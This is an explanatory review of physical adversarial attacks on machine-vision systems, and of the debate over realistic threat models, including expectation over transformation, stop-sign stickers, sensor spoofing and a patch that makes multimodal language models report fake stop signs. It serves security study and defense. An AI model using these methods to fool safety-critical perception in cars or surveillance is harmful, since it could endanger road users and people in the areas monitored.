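For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together that colour's distances from all the printable colours. If a printable colour matches it exactly, that distance is zero, and so is the product. Only colours without an exact match add to the penalty.

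Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in front of a camera. They had trained the face recognition networks, one to recognise 10 people and another to recognise 143, so they knew the weights. Each wearer who aimed only to avoid recognition succeeded at least 80% of the time. Impersonation was less reliable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, but another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. The researchers also achieved impersonation against a commercial face recognition system without knowing its internals. In 2019 the same team described sturdier and less conspicuous frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*.

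### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

Both 2016 experiments kept the camera close to its subject and nearly still. A car approaching a stop sign records it from many distances and angles, and Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation defeats the attack.

They photographed real stop signs from a car, altered the pictures with three existing attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the sheets were much smaller than real signs, these distances corresponded to a few metres on the road. Their main target was a *detector*, which finds and labels objects in a whole scene, whereas a classifier labels a single picture. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found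 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an adversarial example that works from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact".

The experiment was weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector already missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections for the attack to prevent. In a test of only 30 signs, a one-step attack on a classifier worked better at the longer distance. There the classifier recognised 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the unaltered ones, compared with 47% and 67% close up. Lu and colleagues noted that this attack's pattern was coarser and concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance, as one would expect of attacks computed for a single view.

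The method that answered their question, *expectation over transformation*, appeared the same month in a paper by Anish Athalye and Ilya Sutskever. The attacker looks for one altered object that works on average over many simulated views:

choose x′ to minimise E[ L(f(t(x′)), y\*) ], while keeping E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] below ε

- x is a picture of the original object and x′ is the altered version.
- t is one viewing condition, such as "from ten metres, turned by 20 degrees, in dim light", and t(x′) is the picture that a camera would then produce.
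- E is the average over conditions drawn at random from a collection T, which the attacker chooses.
- f is the model, y\* is the label the attacker wants, and the loss L is small when the model gives that label.
- d measures how different the altered and original objects look under the same condition, and ε limits the average difference.

Suppose one pattern makes the model 99% confident in the wrong label from 5 metres but only 5% confident from 10 and 20 metres, while another makes it 60% confident from all three. An attack computed only for 5 metres would produce the first pattern. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence, the first pattern has an average loss of about 2.0 and the second about 0.5. Expectation over transformation minimises the average loss, so it would produce the second.

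The average covers only the conditions in T and guarantees nothing about any single view. Athalye and colleagues later used the method to 3D-print small objects that fooled a classifier from a range of angles.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) objected that simulation alone may miss real physical effects. They averaged over both artificial variations and real photographs of a sign at different distances, angles and light levels. They also confined the changes to the sign itself, because an attacker can't control the background, and used the printability penalty from the glasses experiment. This produced black and white stickers that looked like street art.

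They put the stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Their classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs, though sometimes narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, its confidence was 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for "Stop". A second design, which looked like graffiti, succeeded in two thirds of the positions. They then filmed the sign with the first design on a phone from a car driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier mistook the stop sign for the speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames, but labelled a clean stop sign correctly in every frame.

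These results show that a changing viewpoint alone doesn't protect a classifier. They don't refute Lu and colleagues on detectors, because the paper didn't cover detectors. Eykholt and colleagues reported a detector attack in a separate note that December. For the classifier tests, they had built the classifier, knew its weights, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they used partly random crops instead, the classifier gave the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases on average and a wrong label of any kind in 90%.

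The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) presented the result as demonstrating a real-world threat. A test with hand-cropped pictures cannot establish that, and an attacker might find it easier to knock the sign over.

### A production car in 2019

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues attacked the sign reader of a car on the market without access to its model. They worked in the automotive security unit of Harman, a supplier to carmakers. They used expectation over transformation to compute altered speed-limit signs against their own classifier. They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool the car too, so they filmed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and kept the roughly 100 that a second classifier misread. They then printed a selection of these at full size.

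They then drove the car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour, over several hours of changing daylight. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the sign reader, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car reported the speed they had chosen, or if its sign reader froze for about a minute, an effect they had not expected. They counted it as a failure if the car did not respond to the sign.

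The 40% applies to signs that had already passed a demanding selection. An arbitrary altered sign would do much worse, but this doesn't undermine the result, because a patient attacker could select signs in the same way. The researchers recorded the sign reader's output but did not show that the car would drive at the wrong speed.

Morgulis and colleagues also found that the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms are a poor guide to which changes people notice. For example, a small red circle on a white sign can have a smaller ℓ₂ norm than a pale grey one, even though a driver would spot the red one at once. They therefore kept their changes to shades of grey, which could pass for wear or sun damage, and judged visibility by eye.

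### Attacks on the sensor

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor, or with the light that reaches it, without altering the object. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small device that shines infrared light onto the wearer's face. People can't see the light, but the camera records it. On a large dataset, the attackers found a workable infrared pattern more than 70% of the time. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the attack is a sticker on the camera. Tencent's security laboratory made a Tesla's automatic wipers start by showing an image of noise on a screen in front of the car.

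LiDAR, which many self-driving cars use alongside cameras, measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. An attacker who fires pulses at the sensor at the right moments can make it record points where there is nothing. In 2019 Yulong Cao and colleagues found that adding such points blindly was not enough, because the object-detection model usually did not detect them as an object. The attacker had to deceive both the sensor and the model. When they calculated where to place the points, about 75% of their attempts produced a false obstacle, which in simulation could make a car brake suddenly.

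Other sensor attacks don't require the model to make an error in the usual sense. Ben Nassi and colleagues showed in 2020 that two commercial driver-assistance systems, in a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye device, treated projected images as real objects even when the images appeared for a fraction of a second. One of these "phantoms" was a human figure projected onto the road. Someone labelling the camera's picture would probably also write "person", but the system was wrong to treat the projection as a solid object.

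Face recognition has an older version of the problem. If an attacker holds up a photograph of an authorised user, the model can identify the face correctly and still admit the wrong person, even if its robust accuracy is perfect. The usual protection is a separate check that a live person is present, which Sharif and colleagues say largely stops attacks with photographs and masks. Nassi and colleagues proposed a similar defence against phantoms, using additional models to check whether a detected object has plausible depth, lighting and surroundings.

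These cases are strong evidence for studying physical attacks directly. A printed perturbation is at least a distorted version of a digital one, but a phantom has no counterpart in the bounded-perturbation setting. In that setting, the correct label is the original image's label, and an attack succeeds only by changing the model's output.

### Surveillance cameras

Most of the experiments above scored attacks on single images. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026), a review of published attacks, argues that such a score is weak evidence of how an attack would affect surveillance. A typical surveillance system detects people, tracks each one from frame to frame and assigns an identity to each track. An attack that hides someone in one frame may achieve nothing if the system detects the person in the next frame and restores the identity.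 Another attack may leave people visible but make the system swap their identities, which could do more damage.

Whether an attack works also depends on the type of sensor. Many systems add a thermal camera at night, and a pattern printed on a shirt may not change a person's heat image. Researchers have responded with heated accessories, infrared clothing and patterns designed for both kinds of camera. Some recent clothing works only when the wearer heats it, which makes testing harder because a system may perform normally until the garment is heated and then fail.

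Dela Cruz and colleagues want experiments to report how long an attack lasts, which sensors it defeats, how well it works across cameras and distances, and whether someone could plausibly wear or carry it. By this standard, many impressive attacks on detectors have not been shown to work against surveillance, though their review included no tests of its own. They also find that defences lag behind attacks, since those that work for one sensor or type of pattern often fail for another.

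### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

Some experimental driving systems use multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and can explain what a car should do. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make such models report a stop sign that wasn't there. Their patch covered about 1% of the picture. They computed it on other image models, so this was a transfer attack. On 992 street scenes, the digital version fooled GPT-4o in 40.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 14.5%.

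Guo and colleagues then chose ten real scenes, printed the patches and photographed them in place. The digital versions had fooled GPT-4o in five of the ten cases, but the printed ones fooled it in only two. Across the four models in this test, successes fell from 15 in 40 attempts to 8. Successes for the best earlier attack in the comparison fell from 8 to 2. These losses occurred even though Guo and colleagues had used expectation over transformation and a printability penalty.

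Ten scenes are too few for a reliable rate, and the paper is generous in calling its targets "autonomous driving systems". The researchers sent pictures to general-purpose models and asked about the next driving decision, but no vehicle acted on the answers. They left out two models built for driving because they considered them too specialised for a general test.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, used a setup closer to a real car's equipment. Many driving systems combine images from several cameras into a top-down map of the surroundings. The researchers computed a camouflage pattern in a driving simulator, stuck it onto a full-size Audi and recorded the car from a platform with six cameras, at 150 combinations of distance and angle. They counted an attack as successful when a model detected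 the car in normal paint but missed it in camouflage. Against three models that were not used to compute the pattern, the attack succeeded in 51.18% of cases on average, compared with about 36% for the earlier camouflage that had done best in simulation.

One car and one pattern can't show how common the weakness is, and Lyu and colleagues say the effects of lighting and of the pattern's distortion on the bodywork still need systematic study. The pattern also has to be recomputed for a different type of vehicle. In simulation, the camouflage cut one model's detection score from 0.618 to 0.191, but defenders could restore it to 0.615 by training the model further on 500 camouflaged examples. As in the *PhysPatch* experiment, the recorded pictures went to separate perception models, so the experiment didn't test whether a driving system would brake.

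### Still one model in a laboratory

Much research on physical attacks therefore tests a model on its own, a weakness that supporters of this research criticise in digital work. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites 26 papers for laboratory tests and only four for tests on complete products, such as phones that unlock by face.

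How serious this is depends on what a paper claims. Eykholt and colleagues concluded that defenders should not rely on physical noise to protect them. One altered sign that fools the classifier from many viewpoints is enough to support that conclusion, even in a laboratory with hand-cropped pictures. Showing that the attack endangers traffic, however, requires a test of the whole car. The researchers expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, and an attack that succeeds in 84.8% of frames would probably win that vote, but the car may also have a map, other sensors or a rule that overrides the classifier.

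Realistic tests also lack the comparability that makes bounded threat models attractive. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *PADetBench* that physical experiments are slow and expensive, and that two teams can rarely reproduce the same light, shadows and camera angle. A difference in results between two attacks may therefore be due to conditions such as the weather. *PADetBench* instead compares 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors in a driving simulator, where every attack faces the same conditions. This makes the comparison fair, but printing errors and camera noise, which set physical attacks apart, are present only as far as the simulator reproduces them.

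## The case for starting from real attackers

Research on bounded perturbations and on physical attacks usually starts with a way to make a model err. Other researchers start with an attacker's goal, such as selling counterfeit sunglasses through spam, and ask what the cheapest way to achieve it would be. They argue that a threat model is useful for security only if an attacker would plausibly choose the attack it describes over the alternatives. Often the cheapest attack requires no knowledge of machine learning, and the cheapest defence doesn't involve changing the model.

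### Five sets of rules for the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues made this case to the deep learning community in 2018. They classified attackers by *action space*, the inputs an attacker may submit, which depends partly on the attacker's starting point. In the usual bounded game, the attacker receives a random picture and must alter it, whereas a spammer can write a new message from scratch.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
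|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | People banned from a building walk past its guards and face recognition cameras in disguise |
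| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required message or function | A spammer sends an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The streaming pirate has to show this match, but can crop it, add a border or film it off a television screen. The viewers see the changes but don't mind, because they want the pirate to succeed. The building's guards watch for odd behaviour but don't know the banned faces. Any member of the group can try to get in, wearing any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. The thief can hold anything up to the phone, because nobody is watching.

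For the first row, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found none. Subtlety often helps an attacker, since it may provide deniability or delay discovery. But an attacker who can't make an undetectable change can make a visible one or pick a different starting point. Even so, well over fifty papers on defences had used rules closest to this row.

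Gilmer and colleagues called their scenarios sketches and accepted that a suitable example might still be found. A copyright filter still needs to resist small changes, since a pirate can make both small and large ones.

A filter that withstands small changes may still fail. In a test on handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the best defence of the time, which nobody had broken under its own ℓ∞ rules, by changing only background pixels that were not near the digit. People could still read the digits, but the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, trying new angles until the model misread the digit. This attack needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries.

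### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on bounded perturbations often mentioned an attacker who alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues asked why this attacker would bother with a subtle alteration. Computing one takes expertise, and the result may not work on the car's actual model or in different light. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over takes no skill or knowledge of the model, and works from every angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, and shops sell T-shirts with speed limit signs printed on them. A car therefore needs a safe way to deal with missing and misleading signs, whether or not anyone attacks its classifier.

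This is a good argument against using the stop sign to justify research on tiny perturbations. It is weaker against research on the plainly visible stickers that Eykholt and colleagues tested. Human drivers will notice a fallen sign and may report it, but a sign that only machines misread might stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues themselves acknowledge that less noticeable attacks have this kind of advantage.

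They applied the same test to other examples from the literature. A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person reviewing the photograph could still read the plate. The driver would do better with a spray or fake mud that makes it unreadable to people as well. Someone impersonating an employee at a guarded entrance would prefer a good prosthetic mask to glasses that fool only the camera, because the mask might also fool the guard.

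Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs and so make this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others about how much this matters. In a separate subsection, he argued that the total number of errors is usually the wrong measure for security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. He proposed choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In an example from his earlier work with Kannan and Kurakin, one defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

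The five authors wanted researchers who claim to improve security to name at least one real system and describe its attackers. They cited a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that countered the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time. They thought research on small perturbations could continue, but with a different justification, such as understanding how networks work.

### What the attacker can see

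Apruzzese and colleagues, writing in 2022, thought that the 2018 paper concentrated too much on computer vision and deep learning. Their own team included people from Meta and the security company Norton, and they looked at how companies use models in practice. They sorted deployed systems by how much an outsider can find out:

- An *open* system has public source code. OpenPilot, which steers cars, is an example.
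- A *closed* system hides its code and components, but users can submit an input and see the output. Google Translate works this way.
- An *invisible* system doesn't show its output directly to the people it acts on. A company's network monitor, for instance, may raise an alarm that only the administrators see. An employee whose connection stops working an hour later may not know whether the monitor was responsible.

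Many published attacks send a model thousands of slightly different inputs and use each answer to choose the next input. This method suits a closed system that allows enough queries. Against an invisible system, the attacker may get no answer, or a late one that other systems have influenced.

Facebook's defences against spam are invisible in this sense. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers that a spammer has to get past to post a pornographic picture with a link.

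1. **Automation.** The first layer checks whether a program is posting. If the spammer uses a script to try a thousand versions of the picture in quick succession, the attack should end here.
2. **Access.** Posting requires an account, and most abuse comes from fake or hijacked ones. This layer checks whether the spammer obtained the right to post legitimately. Suppose it finds the account suspicious but isn't sure enough to block it. The post continues, but the next layer may allow the account fewer posts per hour.
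3. **Activity.** This layer looks at how fast the account acts, what it does and whom it contacts. Most people who see the post will ignore it, so one post earns very little and the spammer has to send many. Ordinary users don't behave like that.
4. **Application.** Only now do models examine the content for nudity, hate speech and other banned material. Most academic attacks aim at models of this kind.

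When any layer judges a post malicious, a separate response stage decides what to do about it. It may remove the post, ban the account, ask the user to solve a puzzle, or wait. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer flagged the post, and the same post may get a different response next time. An altered picture that fools the nudity classifier is therefore of little use to a spammer whose account has already failed the second check.

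Apruzzese and colleagues describe the design but don't say how much spam each layer stops, so the case shows what an attacker has to overcome but not how hard that is. They add that simple tricks can still defeat a complex system.

They drew four recommendations from this and other evidence, including a survey of research papers:

- A threat model should state what the attacker knows about every component of the system and what they can do to it. Someone who knows a model's weights but not its preprocessing has only limited knowledge of the system.
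- It should include costs for both attacker and defender.
- Companies and academics should work together. Companies rarely want to release their systems, but they could publish outline diagrams like Facebook's or pay researchers who report weaknesses.
- Researchers should release their code, and colleagues who find errors in it should treat them as something to learn from.

### Counting the costs

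Under the recommendation on costs, the defender first roughly estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what it would earn the attacker with what it would cost them. Multiplying that likelihood by the damage the attack would do gives the risk. The defender then pays for a countermeasure only if it costs less than the risk it removes.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A spammer makes 2 cents on average from each post that gets through, and each of these posts costs the platform 5 cents in complaints and lost users. The spammer can blur the pictures by hand or compute adversarial ones. Each countermeasure would completely stop the attack it targets, and all figures are for one year.

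| | Blurred pictures | Computed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the spammer | $500 | $5,000 |
| Posts that get through | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Spammer's earnings | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Spammer's profit | $1,500 | −$2,000 |
| Likelihood of the attack | 90% | 2% |
| Damage to the platform | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| Risk (likelihood × damage) | $4,500 | $150 |
| Cost of the countermeasure | $1,000 | $3,000 |
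| Worth paying for? | Yes | No |

The computed pictures get more posts through and do more damage than the other attack, but they lose the spammer money. A paper that compared the two attacks only by success rate would rank them in the wrong order for this platform.

The result depends heavily on the attacker's costs. If someone releases a free tool that cuts the cost of computed pictures to $200, the spammer's profit from them rises to $2,800 and they become the better attack. If the likelihood of that attack then rises to 90%, the risk is $6,750 and the $3,000 countermeasure is worth buying, even though the defended model is no weaker than before.

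Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point about malware in a Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. In his view, the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable signature, not the optimisation. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio answered that research on these attacks still makes attackers' work harder and shows that models don't learn what people expect them to learn. Apruzzese and colleagues thought that both had a point but were discussing different attackers, since many papers assume one who works quietly, while companies worry most about large-scale attacks.

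The effort an attack takes is also hard to measure. Researchers often count its queries, but in an evasion contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, the winning entry used the fewest queries but took a great deal of human effort. They suggest estimating the time it takes to write an attack's code, and admit that this is imperfect.

The attacker's gain also need not be the defender's loss. In an example from Apruzzese and colleagues, a company sells a malware detector to a customer, and an attacker gets past it and demands a ransom. If the customer pays, the attacker gains what the customer loses, but the detector's maker may lose almost nothing, because its contract usually protects it. It may even earn money by helping with the recovery. A maker that considers only its own costs could therefore rationally leave a weakness that is expensive for its customers, so anyone building a cost-driven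 threat model needs to specify whose costs it includes.

### When a company can do without a robust model

The strongest version of this position is in the title of a paper by Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They published a revised version in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They call a model robust if an adversary can't easily subvert it. They recommend that most companies put accuracy first and reduce the risk of attack by other means.

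Their argument starts with a simple comparison. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A on unattacked inputs, a robust model's accuracy is lower by z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles any other input. If all errors cost the same, the expected errors per input are

ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

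robust model: 1 − A + z

The two are equal when z = A × p. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. The average loss on the RobustBench leaderboard is much larger, at 4 points or more.

Real robust models also fail under attack more often than this formula assumes. Suppose a company must choose between the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model and the best ordinary classifier, which attacks always fool. Given their accuracies, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when attacks make up more than about 7.3% of inputs.

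Errors rarely all cost the same, however. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves a loan by mistake. An honest customer may return the money, while a fraudster will have moved it abroad. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss of accuracy becomes

z = A × p × k / (1 − p + p × k)

With k = 100 and attacks still at 1% of inputs, the bank should accept a loss of up to 48 percentage points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the acceptable loss falls to 0.94 points. The formula can therefore justify either adopting or rejecting a robust model, depending on p and k.

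Training costs, however, count against robust models. Raff and colleagues say that a robust model can easily cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to train as an ordinary one. That estimate looks high, since standard adversarial training costs roughly 11 times as much as ordinary training, but the extra cost recurs with every retraining.

Their low estimates of p come largely from judgement. They consider attacks by someone who knows everything about a model impractical in most businesses, because such a person usually has easier options. Someone able to tamper with a hospital's scans unnoticed, for example, could simply change the diagnosis in the patient's record. They also cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for fully informed ones. They do call evasion realistic when the attacker can send queries or has partial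 knowledge. For those cases, and for attacks on training data and privacy, they propose measures outside the model:

- **Make access harder.** A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may use the model, and add hand-written rules that are difficult to get round.
- **Shorten the life of an attack.** Regular retraining means that an attack computed against the old model may fail against the new one.
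- **Audit predictions.** Experts check a random sample with care, which puts an upper limit on p. If they check 3,000 inputs and find no attack, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of inputs, provided the experts would recognise one.
- **Sign the training data.** A digital signature on each example and its label reveals later tampering, and the company can go back to an earlier version.
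- **Protect the data.** Adding calibrated noise to results limits what an attacker can learn about individuals. A company can also keep its original data offline and watermark the working copy, so that it can identify the data if a thief uses them.

Raff and colleagues then examined eight incidents and experiments that had been presented as real-world cases. In one, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. In-person registration with a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than a more robust face model. Another was a patterned patch on a hat that stops a system from recognising the wearer. Software could crop out the patch, and the patch may attract the attention the wearer hopes to avoid.

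They thought robustness was necessary in the case of Cylance, an anti-virus product that combined a learned detector with a list of trusted software. Security researchers reverse-engineered the product, found which strings of text it associated with trusted programs, and added them to malicious files, which the detector then accepted. This was the good word attack of 2005 applied to malware detection. Cylance couldn't limit access in the usual way, because anyone could install the product on their own computer and study it.

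From cases like these, Raff and colleagues conclude that robustness is most useful when attackers can take the model apart on their own computers, or when an earlier break-in has exposed the model or its data. They also recommend it for the riskiest models at banks, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They advise everyone else to at least plan for it, because as a company fixes its other weaknesses, an attack on the model will eventually become the easiest one left.

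### Where this reasoning can fail

Some of these savings depend on attackers not knowing how the system works. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems, observed that designers preferred to hide the details of their models, and warned that even well-guarded secrets leak. A leak is especially harmful in machine learning because an attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient directly instead of estimating it from many queries. Two of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues examined involved exposed secrets. One was Cylance, and the other was a face recognition service whose badly configured server left its training data and code open to anyone. They answer that ordinary security failed first in the face recognition case and that a robust model would have been only a second line of defence, but their own approach relies on having several lines of defence.

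Limits on what an attacker can do are more dependable than secrets. A reviewer of the 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues accepted defences against attackers who can only send queries, but rejected those that work only because the attacker doesn't know about them. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed, though they thought it unfair to reject a paper just because its attacker has limited knowledge. Facebook's limits on posting would still slow down a spammer who had read about them, but the spammer's uncertainty about which layer blocked a post is less likely to last. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew the software and the model thoroughly seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so a system that stops responding after several bad inputs can hinder even a fully informed attacker.

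Defenders must also plan for attackers they have not seen. The formula above treats p as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. If a bank installs an accurate but fragile model because nobody has attacked it, the model's fragility may attract attacks, much as the cheaper tool in the illustration made a rare attack common. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker moves first, since the defender can collect examples and train on them. Waiting for the attacker works reasonably well for spam, where the first few thousand messages do little harm, but poorly for a car or a large bank transfer, where the first attack could do serious harm.

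Waiting is riskier still if the defender can't respond quickly. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems in which other software depended on a model's stored outputs, so engineers had to keep the old model running beside the new one until enough new data had accumulated. Known weaknesses therefore persisted for long periods. The researchers recommend assuming an adaptive attacker who knows the defences, and surrounding the model with separate checks that engineers can replace quickly. This is a strong argument for being able to change defences quickly, but a weaker one for training against one particular norm, because the next attacker may not use the kind of perturbation that norm measures.

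Finally, a system with many layers can still depend on one weak model. Facebook's first three layers look for automation, illegitimate access and unusual behaviour. Someone who posts a single intimate picture of a former partner from their own account shows none of these. Apruzzese and colleagues expect real users to cause most of the violations that reach the fourth layer, where detection relies mainly on the content models. The economic argument about spam doesn't apply to this person, who isn't trying to make money and needs only one post to get through. If a small change to the picture fools the classifier, the remaining protection is for somebody to report the post after people have seen it.

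The layers can also fail together. Evtimov and colleagues found systems in which some models acted on the outputs of others. When the first model let an invalid input through, the later ones received data they weren't designed to handle, and an attacker could compromise the whole system. Many of the weaknesses were in the ordinary code that combined the models' outputs, and making each model more accurate didn't remove them.

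## Does fooling a model mean fooling the system?

An attack has *model-level success* if it makes the model's output wrong, and *system-level success* if it changes what the deployed system does. Most experiments with altered road signs measure model-level success, usually as the share of video frames in which the model misses or misreads the sign. But a driver cares whether the car displays the right sign or stops in the right place, and the software between the model and the car's response can cancel the model's error or make it worse.

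### Three attacks on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercially available cars, which they borrowed or rented. The cars were all from model years 2023 or 2024 and from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they name five candidate models, including a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, but do not say which four they tested. They call the cars C1 to C4.

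Each car uses a camera to recognise signs and shows them to the driver. Wang and colleagues tried *hiding attacks*, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the car from noticing it. They chose the three published attacks that had worked in printed form against models other than the one used to compute them. These were a 2018 attack on detectors by Eykholt and colleagues, the team behind the stop sign stickers, and attacks by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers and checked that they still worked on academic models.

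The researchers computed each attack on two public detectors, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, and used the results as transfer attacks on the cars. Only C2 reads both kinds of sign. They ran each of the resulting 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car three times on the roof of a parking structure.

| Car | Sign | Combinations tested | Combinations that hid the sign | Does the car remember a sign that has gone? |
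|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, and the other 28 had no effect in any run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, or 51.6% on average. Those rates predicted the results on the cars poorly. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest reported rate and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it fooled none of these four cars. One version of the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest reported rate, worked on C2 every time.

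The 6.67% and the 51.6% don't measure quite the same thing. Earlier work generally counted video frames. Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign, and an attack succeeded only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Their average is also a better guide to whether these attacks work on cars in general than to whether a particular car is safe. Two of the six attempts to hide a stop sign from C2 were completely reliable, and an attacker who finds out which car is vulnerable doesn't need the attack to work on the other three cars. The researchers reported the results to C2's manufacturer.

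With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The 84 failed runs are good evidence that these attacks don't work on most cars, but much weaker evidence about any single combination. More repeats would have been hard to arrange, because the tests already took over two hours per car and the light changes during a longer session. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, the speed limit of the parking structure. They also measured only what the car displayed, so even the two successes don't show that a car would drive through a junction.

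The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they added up the sales of all five candidate brands, including one they didn't test, and assumed that every car from a brand has the same system.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was protecting them. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. The researchers call this *spatial memorisation*. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the sign and its position until it has driven past. Ordinary object tracking discards a missing object within about three seconds.

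With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the car has ten such moments on its approach, and that success at one has no bearing on success at the next. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each moment succeeds overall with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A fake sign that fools the car with only 10% probability at each moment succeeds overall with probability

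1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The hiding attack looks nine times as good as the fake sign when judged by single frames, but on this car it would succeed about half as often.

The researchers' own metrics use the same calculation but allow the success rate to vary along the road:

SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ), with m = d / (v × t)

SysHA is the system-level success rate of a hiding attack, and SysAA is that of an appearing attack, which uses a fake sign. The car can detect the sign from distance d, travels at speed v and must detect the sign for time t to memorise it. These values divide the approach into m stretches, and each f is the attack's success rate per frame in one stretch. Experiments usually report success over n fixed ranges instead, so the published formulas raise each range's factor to the power m/n. For example, m is ten if the car travels at 25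 mph, detects the sign from 30 metres and memorises it in about 0.27 seconds.

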